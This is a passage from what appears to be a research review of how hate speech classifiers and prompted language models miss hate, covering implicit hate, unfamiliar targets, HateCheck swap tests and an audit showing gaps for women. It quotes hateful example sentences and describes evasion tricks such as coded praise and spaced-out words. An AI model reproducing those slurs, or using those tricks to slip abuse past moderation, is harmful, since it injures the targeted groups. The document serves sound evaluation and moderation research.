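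The counts suggest two reasons. In the Founta data, 92% of posts without a keyword were normal, compared with 17% of posts with one, so the absence of a keyword was a strong sign that a post was normal. In the Davidson data, keywords barely separated the labels, since 96% of normal posts also contained one. But only 22 abusive posts in the dataset lacked a keyword, so the model had almost no examples of such abuse to learn from.

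"Deport every last one of them" counts as implicit abuse under this method because it contains no slur or swear word. Yin and Zubiaga warn about this and advise readers to look at the direction of the differences more than their size. They also compared different posts, rather than the same post with and without its keyword.

In *Latent Hatred*, ElSherief, Ziems and colleagues (2021) built a corpus in which only 3.2% of the hateful tweets contain expletives, compared with about 70% in the Davidson and Founta data. They define implicit hate speech as coded or indirect language, such as sarcasm or metaphor, that disparages a protected group or person or conveys prejudice about them. They started with 4.7 million tweets from the accounts of prominent American hate groups, kept those on each ideology's typical topics, and removed any that an existing classifier flagged as offensive or that contained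 words on lists of slurs and profanity. Crowd workers labelled 4,909 of the remaining tweets as implicit hate, 933 as explicit hate and 13,291 as not hateful.

Expert annotators then sorted the implicit tweets into types. Three made up 88% of them:

- White grievance presents the majority as the real victim of racism, as in "Black lives matter and white lives don't? Sounds racist".
- Incitement includes praise for hate groups and their ideologies.
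- Stereotypes and misinformation tie a group to crime or terrorism, or deny the Holocaust.

Claims of inferiority, irony and veiled threats (covered in a later section) were rarer. One tweet in the inferiority class reads, "It's not a coincidence the best places to live are majority white."

The collectors removed whatever the older tools could catch, so the corpus is useful for estimating r0 but can't show what share of all hate is implicit.

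Training on such posts helps, but classifiers still miss many of them. *Specializing General-purpose LLM Embeddings for Implicit Hate Speech Detection across Datasets* (2025) reports results for a simple classifier trained on this corpus, using a language model's numerical representation of each tweet. It caught 67% of the hateful tweets but also flagged 19% of the harmless ones.

LLMs given only instructions have done no better. In *Improving Implicit Hate Speech Detection via a Community-Driven Multi-Agent Framework* (2026), a model prompted in three different ways caught between 42% and 59% of implicit hate. In *SMARTER*, Nghiem, Sachdeva and Daumé (2025) asked several models to sort the *Latent Hatred* tweets into implicit hate, explicit hate and neither. Without any examples in the prompt, GPT-4.1 reached a macro-F1 of 0.60 and GPT-5-chat 0.51, while models trained on the full training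 set reached 0.61 or 0.62. A model also scores lower for calling implicit hate explicit, so these scores can't be converted into miss rates. OpenAI has since released stronger models, which may do better.

The clearest recent figures come from Persian tweets. For *ParsHate*, Bokaei, Magdy and Webber (2026) had three native speakers label 10,000 tweets from 2013 to 2022. Half were sampled at random and half were chosen to cover an existing classifier's range of scores evenly, so the sample did not depend on a keyword search. Implicit hate made up only 7% of the hateful tweets, but about 31% of those missed by the best model, a version of Llama 3 trained on tweets from all ten years.

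Llama 3's recall on implicit hate was 3.7%, and that of a similarly trained Gemma 3 was 5.0%. Both figures slightly understate how well the models detected hate, because recognising the hate but naming the wrong target also counted as an error. Llama 3 labelled the tweet harmless in 83% of its errors on implicit hate, so it missed about 80% of implicit hate outright. Implicit hate made up 31% of all misses, which puts Llama 3's recall on explicit hate at roughly 87%.

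With those values the formula gives an overall recall of 0.82 on this mix of tweets. If half of the hateful tweets had been implicit, the same model would have caught little more than half of the hate. The 7% figure also limits the damage, since in this sample most hate was overt and most misses were too. (The dataset defines hate broadly, and about three quarters of the hateful tweets attacked political targets.)

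Implicit hate made up a smaller share, 22%, of the hateful tweets missed by GPT-5, which Bokaei and colleagues used without training. They consider this a partial improvement, but GPT-5 also missed more hate overall, with a recall of 68% against 79%, so the smaller share may not mean that it missed fewer implicit tweets. It also flagged harmless metaphors more often.

### When the target is unfamiliar

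Researchers test the effect of an unfamiliar target by training a classifier on hate against some groups and testing it on hate against others. In *How Hate Speech Varies by Target Identity*, Yoder, Ng and colleagues (2022) built a separate collection of posts for each of ten groups, including women, Muslims and Arabs, Jews, and white people. Each collection drew equal amounts of hate from the same four source datasets, and 30% of its posts were hateful, so differences between platforms or labelling teams should not explain the results. They trained DistilBERT, a smaller version of BERT, on each collection and tested it on all of them. F1 on hate was often above 70 when the training and test groups were the same and below 40 when they were different.

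Classifiers transferred less poorly between related groups. Those trained on hate about race did better on hate about religion than on hate about gender or sexuality. The kind of group mattered more than whether it was socially dominant or marginalised.

In *Tad*, Xi and Singh (2024) tested BERT on categories of target that were left out of its training data. The posts came from HateXplain, a set of Twitter and Gab posts labelled as hateful, offensive or normal. They first trained and tested BERT on one of three categories, then trained it on the other two and tested it on the first.

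| Category tested | Macro-F1, trained on the same category | Macro-F1, trained on the other two | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ethnicity | 0.653 | 0.547 | 0.106 |
| Religion | 0.635 | 0.501 | 0.134 |
| Sexual orientation | 0.566 | 0.454 | 0.112 |

The drop for sexual orientation seems to come from differences in vocabulary. A shortage of training examples can't explain it, because that category has only 201 hateful posts and the other two together have 2,496, yet training on the larger set produced the worse classifier. The words that most influenced a simpler classifier differed by category. For ethnicity, they were mainly racial slurs, along with "jews", "white" and "ghetto". For religion, they included "muslim" and "islam", and for sexual orientation, "gay", "queer" and "lesbian". Little of what the classifier learned from one list would help it with the others, so it misses hate against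 an unfamiliar target partly because the words it relies on are absent.

Neither study shows how much of the drop comes from missed hate, because F1 also falls when false alarms rise. Xi and Singh's categories also differ in their share of hateful posts, which is 54% for ethnicity but 18% for sexual orientation. However, Xi and Singh used a fifth of the held-out category to tune the models, so the drop might be larger for a truly new target.

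A classifier can perform worse on attacks against a group even when its training data includes that group. *Reducing Target Group Bias in Hate Speech Detectors* (2021) found that a leading model did significantly worse on attacks against gay men and Black women than on attacks against other groups. Accuracy was generally lower for groups with fewer training examples.

Negretti and Raimundo (2024), in *Evaluating Hate Speech Detection to Unseen Target Groups*, tested directly whether Slavic names affect a classifier with no training on hate against Slavic people. They ran it on tweets about the war in Ukraine, then hid the grammatical subject of each tweet. This changed the classification of 7% of the tweets, compared with 33% of texts about Latinos from another dataset. The result fits the idea that Slavic names have little effect on the classifier, but the evidence is weak because the tweets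 were unlabelled and many of their subjects probably weren't groups.

### When the words are polite

In *Towards Procedural Fairness*, Nejadgholi, Balkır and colleagues (2022) tested how the tone of words affects the scores of a public toxicity model trained on 1.8 million reader comments. Its developer had already adjusted the model to reduce false alarms on identity terms. They added short sentences such as "They are terrible" or "They are wonderful" to random tweets, using 100 adjectives at each of five levels from very negative to very positive. Very negative sentences raised the toxicity score by 0.22 on average, and negative ones by 0.12. Neutral and positive sentences barely changed it, and very positive ones lowered it by 0.01.

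This is only weak evidence against the idea that kind words lower scores, because most random tweets presumably score close to zero already, which left praise almost no room to lower them. To find out whether praise can make a classifier miss a hateful post, someone would have to add the same sentences to posts that score high. The experiment does show that negative words raise the score, and an insult phrased as a compliment lacks those words.

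They also tested sentences that name a group. They measured how often slightly shifting the model's internal representation of a text toward a sentence such as "Muslims are wonderful" raised the score. For gay people, Black people and Muslims, this frequency stayed high even with very positive adjectives. Praise did not cancel the effect of the group's name, so the model may still flag hateful compliments about these groups, but it may also flag sincere ones.

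Disabled people were the exception. The model did not react even to very negative adjectives about them, which can directly cause it to miss hate. The test covered only one model and one sentence pattern, and it gives no miss rate because it used no labelled posts.

People hide hate in pleasant language. *Cracking the Code* (Wei, Li and colleagues, 2025) lists ironic praise among six common ways of coding hate in Chinese and English. Chinese internet users, for example, now use "little fairy", once a compliment for beautiful women, as a misogynistic term.

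*Sledgehammer or Scalpel?* (2026) describes two misses by a system built specifically to detect implicit hate. One text hid an insult to women in workplace vocabulary, including the Chinese word for a promotion. The other alluded to the persecution of a minority using "enjoy" and "facilities", and the system apparently interpreted it as a harmless scene. The paper attributes both misses to the pleasant words. That is plausible, but two examples can't establish it, and recognising the allusion to persecution also requires historical knowledge. Replacing "enjoy" with a neutral verb and scoring the text again would begin to test the explanation.

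### When the operator raises the threshold

When a classifier relies on words, raising its threshold for flagging posts is more tempting but also causes it to miss more hate. Its false alarms cluster on harmless posts that mention particular groups, so the people it is meant to protect have good reason to complain. Once the threshold rises, hateful posts with slurs still score above it, but those that only name the group fall below it along with the harmless posts.

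Developers can cause the same losses by training a model to ignore which group a post mentions. *Hate Speech Detection with Generalizable Target-aware Fairness* (2024) compared methods of doing this on comments about Muslims and white people, after training on comments about other groups. Two of the earlier methods kept false-alarm rates almost equal between the two unseen groups, but their F1 scores were only 0.36 and 0.42, with accuracies of 59% and 62%.

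Together, these results imply that about half the test comments were hateful, which would mean the two methods caught only roughly a quarter of the hate. The paper's own method, GetFair, caught about 70%, but it also flagged more than a fifth of the harmless comments. An even false-alarm rate therefore doesn't show that a classifier finds hate against a new group, because the classifier may just be flagging very little.

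### Missing words or missing knowledge?

Many of these misses may have another explanation, because posts without familiar hateful words often also take background knowledge to understand. For example, the best model from Bokaei and colleagues missed a tweet asking Iran's clerics what colour of rope they would prefer. None of the words is hateful alone, and a reader has to know that the offer of a rope is a call for hanging.

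Their other results also point to missing knowledge. Tweets that relied on cultural or historical references were harder for the models than any other kind of implicit hate, including sarcasm. The human labellers had the same trouble, though they were not relying on a list of slurs. Their agreement, corrected for chance, was 0.43 on cultural references and 0.55 on sarcasm and figurative language, mainly because some of them recognised allusions that others missed.

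Sometimes the information needed to recognize hate is in the conversation around a comment. "Good, one less" is harmless under a story about speed cameras and hateful under one about a murdered trans woman. A classifier that receives only the comment can't tell the two uses apart, however well it processes language.

But missing knowledge can't explain every missed case. Nobody needs special background to see that "All immigration of non-whites should be ended", another tweet from *Latent Hatred*, is hostile. The sharp drops on unfamiliar targets are also hard to explain by a lack of historical and cultural knowledge alone, since much abuse of an unfamiliar group is plain.

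*ParsHate* also reports a model error that looks like a word shortcut. One tweet mourned Mahsa Amini, whose case became a focus of protest in Iran in 2022, and cursed the authorities over what they had done to "this girl". The model detected the hate but labelled the target as gender, apparently because of the word "girl".

The two explanations can also apply to the same miss. A model that doesn't recognise an allusion can rely only on the surface words, and if those are harmless, it will pass the post.

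To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter has to change one thing at a time and see whether the score moves.

| Change | If the model relies on words | If it lacks knowledge | If it lacks the conversation |
|---|---|---|---|
| In a plainly hateful post that the model catches, replace the familiar hateful word with a rarer one of the same meaning | Score falls | Little change, if the model knows the rarer word | Little change |
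| Add a note explaining the allusion | Little change, if the note contains no hateful words | Score rises | Little change |
| Add the posts that came before | Little change, if those posts contain no hateful words | Little change | Score rises |

The word replacement is one of several related tests, including HateCheck and identity swaps, that the next section describes. Adding a note can mislead the experimenter, because a note explaining that the rope stands for hanging introduces the word "hanging", and a model that relies on words may react to that. The experimenter should therefore add the same note to a harmless post about rope. If both scores rise, the model has probably responded to the note's words.

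Researchers have drawn the added note from several sources. ElSherief and colleagues linked tweets to entries in Wikidata, a public database of facts. Wei and colleagues report that a later attempt with Wikipedia summaries brought only limited gains, because many abbreviations and borrowed words have no entry. In *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025), an LLM writes the background for each post. This avoids the problem of missing entries but depends on the LLM interpreting the allusion correctly.

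Wei and colleagues gave models a general description of the six ways of coding hate. With one Llama 2 model, F1 on the *Latent Hatred* tweets rose from 0.63 to 0.70. Knowledge about coded language seems to have helped, but too much of it made the models call neutral statements about sensitive groups hateful, a side effect that the harmless control post would expose. The multi-agent system added agents that represent the targeted communities, which raised the share of implicit hate it caught to 75%. Its F1 rose too, so it was not simply flagging everything. The reason for this improvement is similarly ambiguous, because the extra agents could have supplied knowledge or made the system more willing to look past polite wording. Its remaining errors involved stereotypes that require wider social and political knowledge.

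This is easier to check with an LLM. The experimenter can ask it in a separate conversation what offering a rope to a cleric means. If the LLM explains the offer correctly but still doesn't flag the tweet, it can interpret the offer but didn't apply that interpretation when classifying the tweet.

*Compositional Generalisation for Explainable Hate Speech Detection* (2025) offers a suitable design for testing classifiers on unfamiliar targets. Its tests combine new targets with familiar attacks, familiar targets with new attacks, and new targets with new attacks. A classifier that fails when a familiar attack is paired with a new name has learned to rely too much on names. If it fails only when the attack is new, the name was not the problem, and the next step is to check whether the new attack was hard to understand or merely used different words.

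## Tests that change the words and hold the rest fixed

Suppose a classifier misses 30% of the hateful posts about women in a held-out sample but only 10% of those about Muslims. The word "women" may be lowering its scores, but the posts about women may also contain fewer slurs or more sarcasm, or the people who labelled them may have been stricter. A controlled test removes these differences by taking one sentence, such as "I can't stand Muslims", changing only the name of the group, and comparing the classifier's verdicts. If the classifier reliably flags one version and passes the other, the change of name caused the difference.

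Held-out samples also share the quirks of the training data. Röttger (2023), in *Improving the Evaluation and Effectiveness of Hate Speech Detection Models*, reports that macro-F1 on the Waseem and Hovy tweets rose from around 74 with an older method to 88 with BERT. In those tweets, the word "football" predicted sexism, so part of the gain may have come from BERT making better use of such words.

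### HateCheck

Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) built *HateCheck*, the best-known controlled test of hate speech classifiers. They read earlier research, interviewed 21 people from 16 organisations that work on online hate, and listed 59 things a classifier ought to get right. They kept the 29 "functions" for which they could write short English texts with a clear label. They left out humour because people disagree about which jokes are hateful. In 18 functions the right label is "hateful". The other 11 contain harmless sentences worded as closely as possible to hateful ones, such as "I love immigrants" beside "I hate immigrants".

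Most cases come from templates with a gap for the group's name, filled with each of seven groups in turn: women, trans people, gay people, Black people, disabled people, Muslims and immigrants. Five trained annotators labelled each of the 3,901 cases. The researchers removed the 22 cases on which fewer than four annotators agreed with the intended label, along with every other case from the same templates. That left 3,728 cases, 2,563 hateful and 1,165 harmless.

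Three of the functions show how the test works:

- Implicit derogation is hate without slurs, as in "[group] belong in a zoo" or "I'd rather die than date [group]". The reader has to infer the contempt.
- Negated hate is harmless, as in "No [group] deserves to die". It contains a group name and a violent word, so a model that merely adds up cues will flag it.
- Hate with added spaces, as in "I want to k i l l all [group]", is easy for a person to read, but the expected word is no longer there in its usual form.

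Around the start of 2021, Röttger and colleagues ran the test on two BERT models they had trained, one on the Davidson tweets and the other on the Founta tweets. They also tested two commercial services, Perspective API and SiftNinja, which is made by Two Hat. For Perspective, they used the "identity attack" score with a cut-off of 0.5. The table gives the percentage of cases that each got right.

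| Cases | BERT (Davidson) | BERT (Founta) | Perspective API | SiftNinja |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Implicit derogation | 71.4 | 61.4 | 85.0 | 0.0 |
| Negated hate (harmless) | 12.8 | 12.0 | 3.8 | 96.2 |
| Hate with added spaces | 43.9 | 37.6 | 74.0 | 22.5 |
| All hateful cases | 75.5 | 65.5 | 89.5 | 9.0 |
| All harmless cases | 36.0 | 48.5 | 48.2 | 86.6 |

SiftNinja did well on harmless cases because it flagged hardly anything. The other three behaved much as one would expect of models that react to particular words. They flagged nearly every sentence like "No Muslim deserves to die", and their detection rates were 14 to 20 percentage points lower for implicit derogation than for open dehumanisation such as "[group] are scum".

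However, these three models did even worse on hate expressed with a slur, as in "You are just a [slur] to me", than on implicit derogation. They got 60%, 41% and 66% of the slur cases correct. A model can only use a slur as a cue if it has learned that slur, and the models' results on reclaimed slurs varied greatly from slur to slur.

The two BERT models scored almost the same on held-out tweets, with a macro-F1 of 70.8 and 70.3, but they differed on HateCheck. On the templates that name a group, the Davidson model got only 35% of the cases about women right, against 69% to 74% for each of the other groups. The Founta model got 52% right for women but only 37% for disabled people. Perspective API got close to 80% right for every group. The two BERT models had the same architecture, which suggests that the difference between them came from their training data.

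Newer systems mostly score higher. In spring 2025, Willats, Pennington and colleagues ran HateCheck on several moderation services for comparison with their own product (*Classification is a RAG problem*, 2025). OpenAI's hate categories missed none of the 2,563 hateful cases and wrongly flagged only 23 harmless ones. Llama Guard 3 missed 19% of the hateful cases. With the same type of score and the same cut-off as in 2020, Perspective API got 79% of the harmless cases right, up from 48%, but missed 19% of the hateful ones, up from about 10%.

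General-purpose language models varied more. *A Modular Taxonomy for Hate Speech Definitions* (2025) gives error rates for three of them, averaged over prompts with different definitions of hate. Mistral and Flan-T5 missed implicit derogation more often than any other type of hateful test case, with miss rates of 42% and 29%. Llama 3 missed less than 8% of each of these types, but it flagged 94% of the sentences that quote hate to condemn it.

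### Names that raise a score and names that lower it

Earlier sections described identity terms that raise a classifier's score. Swapping the names shows that others lower it.

Jin, Wanner and Koya (2024), in *Disentangling Hate Across Target Identities*, took 333 HateCheck templates, each with a version for all seven groups, and measured how far each version scored above or below the middle score for its template. All the models they tested gave higher scores to sentences about gay people, Black people and Muslims, and lower scores to sentences about women and disabled people. The largest shift was a rise of 0.34 (on a scale from 0 to 1) for sentences about Black people. It came from ToxDect, which Zhou and colleagues had trained to be less biased by words and dialect.

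They then measured recall on hateful sentences written by GPT-3.5, from the test suite *GPT-HateCheck* (Jin, Wanner and Shvets, 2024).

| Group | ToxDect | Perspective API | Llama Guard 3 (8B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 0.25 | 0.62 | 0.83 |
| Disabled people | 0.23 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
| Immigrants | 0.36 | 0.58 | 0.79 |
| Trans people | 0.35 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| Gay people | 0.81 | 0.95 | 0.99 |
| Black people | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
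| Muslims | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.99 |

Recall was high for groups whose names raised the score and mostly low for women and disabled people. This suggests that the names affected recall, but GPT-3.5 wrote different sentences about each group, so some of the gap may come from the sentences.

Giving a group's name a high score also leads detectors to flag harmless text. *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* (2026), which tested detectors on text written by language models, found that Perspective API correctly flagged 87 hateful texts about gay people but also flagged 508 harmless ones. At least one detector flagged a text that began by calling gay people awesome.

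In *Lost in Moderation*, Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues (2025) tested five commercial services in 2024 by replacing the name of a majority group with that of a minority. Most minority names raised the score, but names for Latino people usually scored lower than "white". The shifts were larger in harmless sentences than in hateful ones, because a hateful sentence often already scores close to the maximum, so a name can add little. Swaps in harmless sentences are therefore a good way to find false alarms, but finding misses requires swapping names in hateful sentences and checking whether any version falls below the threshold.

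The same researchers also tested other words by blanking out parts of misclassified texts and seeing how the score changed. "Lucky", "health" and "brave" were among the words that most lowered the scores of missed hateful texts. This adds to the weak earlier evidence that pleasant words can help hateful texts escape detection. When two of the researchers read a sample of the misses, they attributed 4% to 9% to positive words, depending on the service, and 8% to 15% to an unfamiliar way of naming the target. These shares are rough because the two readers often disagreed. The word tests are also imperfect, since a text with words blanked out is unlike anything people post.

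### An audit of four language models

The most careful swap test of prompted language models is *Same Sentence, Different Construct* (Wang and Song, 2026). It uses the 421 HateCheck templates that are identical for all seven groups, 325 hateful and 96 harmless. In September 2026, Wang and Song gave the resulting 2,947 sentences and the rest of HateCheck to four models from Chinese developers: DeepSeek Flash, GLM-5.3-Flash, Hy4 Preview and MiniMax M3.1 Flash. The prompt asked for a label (hateful or non-hateful), a confidence score and a brief reason, and did not define hate speech.

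Their main measure is the excess error for a group:

Δ_g = (1/|T|) × Σ_t [ e_tg − (1/6) × Σ_h≠g e_th ]

Here T is the set of templates, and e_tg is 1 if the model gets template t wrong for group g and 0 otherwise. The second sum runs over the other six groups. If a model misses a hateful sentence only when it is about women, that template contributes 1 to the sum for women. If it also misses the sentence for one other group, the template contributes 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. If it misses all seven versions, the template contributes 0, because the sentence is equally hard whichever group it is about. Wang and Song calculate the excess separately for hateful templates, where errors are misses, and for harmless ones, where errors are false alarms.

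| Model | Balanced accuracy | Excess misses for women (percentage points) | 95% interval | Hateful templates whose verdict depended on the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Flash | 0.966 | 4.4 | 2.3 to 6.6 | 6.2% |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | 0.965 | 1.6 | 0.4 to 3.1 | 2.2% |
| Hy4 Preview | 0.959 | 8.3 | 5.4 to 11.2 | 10.5% |
| MiniMax M3.1 Flash | 0.953 | 0.6 | −0.1 to 1.5 | 0.9% |

Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of hateful cases and the share of harmless cases that a model gets right. All four models are excellent and nearly equal by this measure. But out of 325 hateful statements, Hy4 missed about 27 more when they were about women than when they were about an average other group, and DeepSeek missed about 14 more. Hy4's miss rate was also 2.9 points higher for immigrants than for an average other group. No model clearly missed more statements about any other group.

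Each group makes up only a seventh of these cases, so a gap for one group has little effect on the average. Removing Hy4's entire gap for women would raise its recall on the templates by 1.2 points and its balanced accuracy by 0.6. Choosing a model by balanced accuracy could even lead to a larger gap for women, since DeepSeek had the highest score and the second-largest gap, while MiniMax had the lowest score and almost no gap.

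Many of the missed statements were blunt. Hy4 failed to flag "Women are just so sickening" and "I really can't stand women like you". Its 32 misses about women covered 13 functions. They included nine misspelled or oddly spaced sentences, eight expressions of strong dislike and four sentences with profanity.

The intervals in the table are probably somewhat too narrow. Wang and Song calculated them by resampling templates as if they were independent, but some templates are misspelled variants of others, and Hy4 tended to miss a sentence and its variant together. The large effect for Hy4 would still be clear with wider intervals, but the small gap for GLM might not.

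### The reasons the models gave

When a model missed a hateful statement about women but correctly flagged the same sentence about another group, Wang and Song compared its reasons for the two decisions. Hy4 did not flag "I really can't stand women like you", and its explanation described "personal dislike toward a specific individual based on gender". When the sentence was about trans people, its explanation described a strong aversion toward them "as a group" and called that hate speech.

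A word-matching program counted the templates in which a model denied that the statement about women targeted a group, or treated it as personal, but cited protected status for at least one other group. This happened in 22 of Hy4's 30 missed templates, 9 of DeepSeek's 16 and 4 of GLM's 6. When the models flagged a statement about another group, they seldom called it personal.

These reasons may not explain the labels. The prompt listed the label before the reason, so a model may have generated the reason to fit a label it had already given. Wang and Song therefore treat the reasons as stated criteria, which may differ from the process that produced the label. The reasons still matter because a moderator who reads "personal dislike" beside a score may well accept the score.

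Wang and Song repeated the test with a prompt that included HateCheck's own definition, which lists sex and gender identity. This checked whether the gap arose because the models did not count sex as a protected characteristic. Hy4's excess for women fell from 8.3 to 6.7 points, DeepSeek's from 4.4 to 2.6 and GLM's from 1.6 to 1.5. The gaps for Hy4 and DeepSeek remained clearly above zero.

Wang and Song overstate slightly when they describe the gap as unchanged. The changes for Hy4 and DeepSeek were not statistically significant, but their intervals ran from a slight worsening to improvements of 3.7 and 4.1 points. The definition may have helped somewhat, perhaps a good deal for DeepSeek. Still, naming the protected characteristic was not enough to close the gap.

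The definition also made the results worse for immigrants, for whom Hy4's excess rose from 2.9 to 6.7 points. The definition mentions national or ethnic origin but not immigration status, and Hy4 passed 13 statements it had previously flagged, on the ground that immigrants were not listed. Yet it often failed to apply the definition to women, whom the definition does cover. People who write policies for language models should therefore rerun the swap test after each edit, including for groups the edit doesn't mention.

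### False alarms under the same control

Most of the differences in false alarms between groups disappeared when the sentences were identical except for the group named. GLM, for example, wrongly flagged 10.4% of all harmless HateCheck cases about Black people and no more than 3.6% for any other group. On identical templates, its excess for Black people was 3.6 points, with an interval from 0.2 to 7.8. Eight of its 13 false alarms about Black people involved reclaimed slurs, which HateCheck includes for only some groups.

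The raw comparison had therefore mixed errors on reclaimed slurs with errors on harmless sentences that merely named Black people. GLM handled reclaimed slurs badly, which harms the people who use them, but had much less trouble with the other sentences. The gaps in misses, however, persisted on identical sentences. With only 96 harmless templates, the test could easily fail to detect a small gap in false alarms.

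### Where the gap could arise

The audit shows that changing the name changed the verdict. It can't show where in training this pattern arose, because Wang and Song could see only the models' answers. Because "women" is such a common word, it may have appeared mostly in harmless text and become a weak cue for hate. The people who labelled the training examples may have judged sexism more leniently. Later safety training may also have focused more on race and religion.

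Training labels may help explain the poor result on women for one of the older models, a BERT model that Röttger and colleagues trained on the Davidson tweets. Kim (2025), in *Modeling Offensive Language as a Distinct Class for Hate Speech Detection*, notes that the annotators of those tweets tended to label racist and homophobic terms hateful but sexist ones merely offensive. Röttger and colleagues counted "offensive" as non-hateful, so the labels would have taught the model to treat sexist abuse as non-hateful. This doesn't explain why the model trained on the Founta tweets did worst on disabled people.

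A developer could find the source in a current model by training two copies that differ only in how sexist examples are labelled, then running the same templates on both. Wang and Song argue that the weakness must be structural because it has appeared in very different kinds of model since 2021. But MiniMax hardly showed it, so current models need not have it. Wang and Song also tested no Western models. On the GPT-3.5 sentences, Meta's Llama Guard 3 had lower recall for women and immigrants than for other groups, which suggests that the problem is not confined to Chinese models.

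### Are the templates too simple?

HateCheck's cases average nine words, and real posts are longer and messier, so Jin, Wanner and Shvets built GPT-HateCheck. They had GPT-3.5 write new cases for the 24 HateCheck functions that don't test misspellings. They then used a second model to discard cases that didn't fit, which reduced the set from 5,874 to 4,731.

They ran both suites on HateBERT, a version of BERT trained further on posts from banned Reddit communities. It was less accurate on the new cases in 10 of the 13 hateful functions and more accurate in only one. Its average score for hateful cases fell from 0.91 to 0.77, and its accuracy fell by as much as 30 points in some functions. For instance, it did well on simple templates of dehumanisation but missed "Women are nothing more than objects for men's pleasure." A good result on HateCheck can therefore overstate how much hate a classifier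 will catch elsewhere. Röttger and colleagues similarly note that passing a function shows only the absence of one particular weakness.

The more natural sentences have drawbacks too. Paid annotators agreed with the intended label for about 93% of a sample, so some apparent misses are labelling errors. For example, a sentence saying that all heterosexuals should be "eradicated from society" is labelled harmless, although HateCheck's definition protects every sexual orientation. GPT-3.5 is also an old model, and *Hatebench in the era of safer LLMs* found that detectors did significantly worse on text from GPT-4 and GPT-5. And since each group has its own sentences, the suite can't be used to test the effect of changing only the group's name.

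*SEAHateCheck* (2026) extends the method to Southeast Asian languages. Its test suite found that several models were reasonably accurate on explicit hate but less accurate on subtle or implicit hate.

The templates' simplicity matters less when the purpose is to compare groups. A model that flags a nine-word insult to Muslims but not the same insult to women is inconsistent, whatever it does with longer posts. The templates can't show how large the gap is on a real platform, where insults to women and to Muslims use different words.

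### Could the models have seen the answers?

HateCheck has been public since 2021, so models may have been trained on its sentences and labels. This apparently happened at OpenAI, since the 21 training texts containing "all immigrants", discussed earlier, were probably HateCheck cases. OpenAI's perfect recall in 2025 may therefore be partly due to memorization.

Willats and colleagues put three new targets into the templates: Trump voters, furries (people who identify with animal characters) and homeless people. Based on their published scores, OpenAI's hate categories caught about 86% of the hateful sentences, Llama Guard 3 about 27% and Perspective API about 8%. A low score may be correct under a service's own rules, because most definitions of hate speech don't protect these groups, so these results don't establish that the classifiers fail to generalise beyond familiar names. New templates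 about the original seven groups would test memorisation better.

Memorisation casts more doubt on high scores than on the gap in the audit. A model that had learned the labels of all 421 templates would flag the hateful ones for every group, which would shrink the gap. If the four models had seen HateCheck, their gaps on new sentences may be larger than the measured ones. The exception would be a model that had seen the sentences about only some groups.

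### Disputed labels

Some of HateCheck's labels are debatable, mostly on cases it labels non-hateful. All four models in the audit gave the same wrong answer on 26 cases, nearly ten times as many as Wang and Song would expect by chance. In 24 of these, the target was an individual or an unprotected group. For example, HateCheck labels "You are human garbage" non-hateful because it doesn't attack anyone for belonging to a protected group. The models had been given no definition of hate, and they applied a broader one than HateCheck's.

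Kim's revision of HateCheck adds a third label. Three annotators sorted 192 of its non-hateful cases, plus 62 from a later extension, into hateful, offensive and clean, and agreed unanimously on 72%. The third label also separates a near miss, where a model calls hate offensive, from a complete miss, where it calls hate clean. Kim's model, trained on the Davidson tweets, called only 8% of hateful held-out tweets clean, but it often made this error on the revised HateCheck, which Kim attributes partly to the model's reliance on overt words.

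Kim didn't change the labels of the hateful cases, which account for the gap for women. A few of those labels could be disputed. "I can't stand women like you" might come from someone quarrelling with one woman, while the same sentence about trans people sounds more like an attack on the group. Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues point out that a swap is only fair if the new name doesn't interact with the rest of the sentence, and they consider this assumption safer for harmless text. HateCheck's annotators judged both versions hateful, but they were trained for the task.

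If a template's label changes from hateful to harmless, every 1 in e becomes a 0 and every 0 becomes a 1, so the excess for women keeps its size but changes sign. The model would then be right about women and flag sentences about the other six groups too often, which is still inconsistent but is not a failure to detect hate. Relabeling can't explain misses such as "Women are just so sickening", which attacks women in general. Recalculating the gap without the "like you" templates would show how much of it depends on these disputed cases.

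## Measuring the drop from one test set to another

Template tests can show that a group's name changes how a classifier labels a sentence, but not how much hate the classifier misses on a real platform. To estimate that, researchers test the classifier on posts from a new source and report how far its score drops. The size of the drop depends heavily on the metric and the baseline they use.

### Two baselines

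Ramponi and Tonelli trained one BERT model on each of their four platforms and tested every model on all four. The table gives macro-F1 on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over three training runs. Bold figures are for tests on a model's own platform.

| Trained on | Tested on Reddit | Tested on Twitter | Tested on Gab | Tested on Stormfront |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reddit | **75.8** | 59.3 | 68.2 | 69.6 |
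| Twitter | 60.6 | **68.8** | 66.0 | 67.7 |
| Gab | 64.5 | 61.1 | **71.3** | 67.7 |
| Stormfront | 60.2 | 58.2 | 64.8 | **78.3** |

The Stormfront model scores 78.3 on the Stormfront test set and 58.2 on the Twitter test set. The absolute drop is the difference, 20.1 points. The relative drop is that difference divided by the Stormfront score, or 26%.

This baseline mixes up two things, because Twitter may simply be harder. All three models trained elsewhere got their lowest score there, and even the model trained on Twitter reached only 68.8. With that model as the baseline, the Stormfront model's gap is 10.6 points. The other 9.5 points are the difference between the two models' home scores. (The Twitter model also had about seven times as much training data, which may account for some of the 10.6.)

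The drops measured from the two baselines can differ even more. The Twitter model loses only about one point when it moves to Stormfront, but the model trained on Stormfront scores more than 10 points higher there than the Twitter model does. A small drop can therefore mean that the new test is easy rather than that the model transfers well. The choice of baseline matters when a paper reports a single pair, but averaged over all twelve pairs in the table, both baselines give a drop of 9.6 points, because every home score enters the average three times either way.

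The relative drop can make a loss look small. A program that never flagged anything would get a macro-F1 of about 47 on the Stormfront posts and 49 on the Twitter posts, because it would score very high on the harmless class. The Stormfront model scores 31 points higher than that program on the Stormfront posts but fewer than 10 points higher on the Twitter posts, so it loses more than two thirds of its advantage.

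A drop in macro-F1 also doesn't show whether misses or false alarms went up. Ramponi and Tonelli also measured how often each model flagged harmless posts that mention a minority identity. The model trained on Stormfront flagged 15.7% of such posts on Stormfront but only 5.6% on Twitter. Unless it flagged many harmless tweets that don't mention a minority identity, its low score on Twitter probably comes from missed hate. The Twitter model's rate rose from 11% on Twitter to 40% on Stormfront, so false alarms explain at least part of its drop in score. The published scores don't include recall, which would show whether the models missed more hate.

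### How F1 can fall when the model hasn't changed

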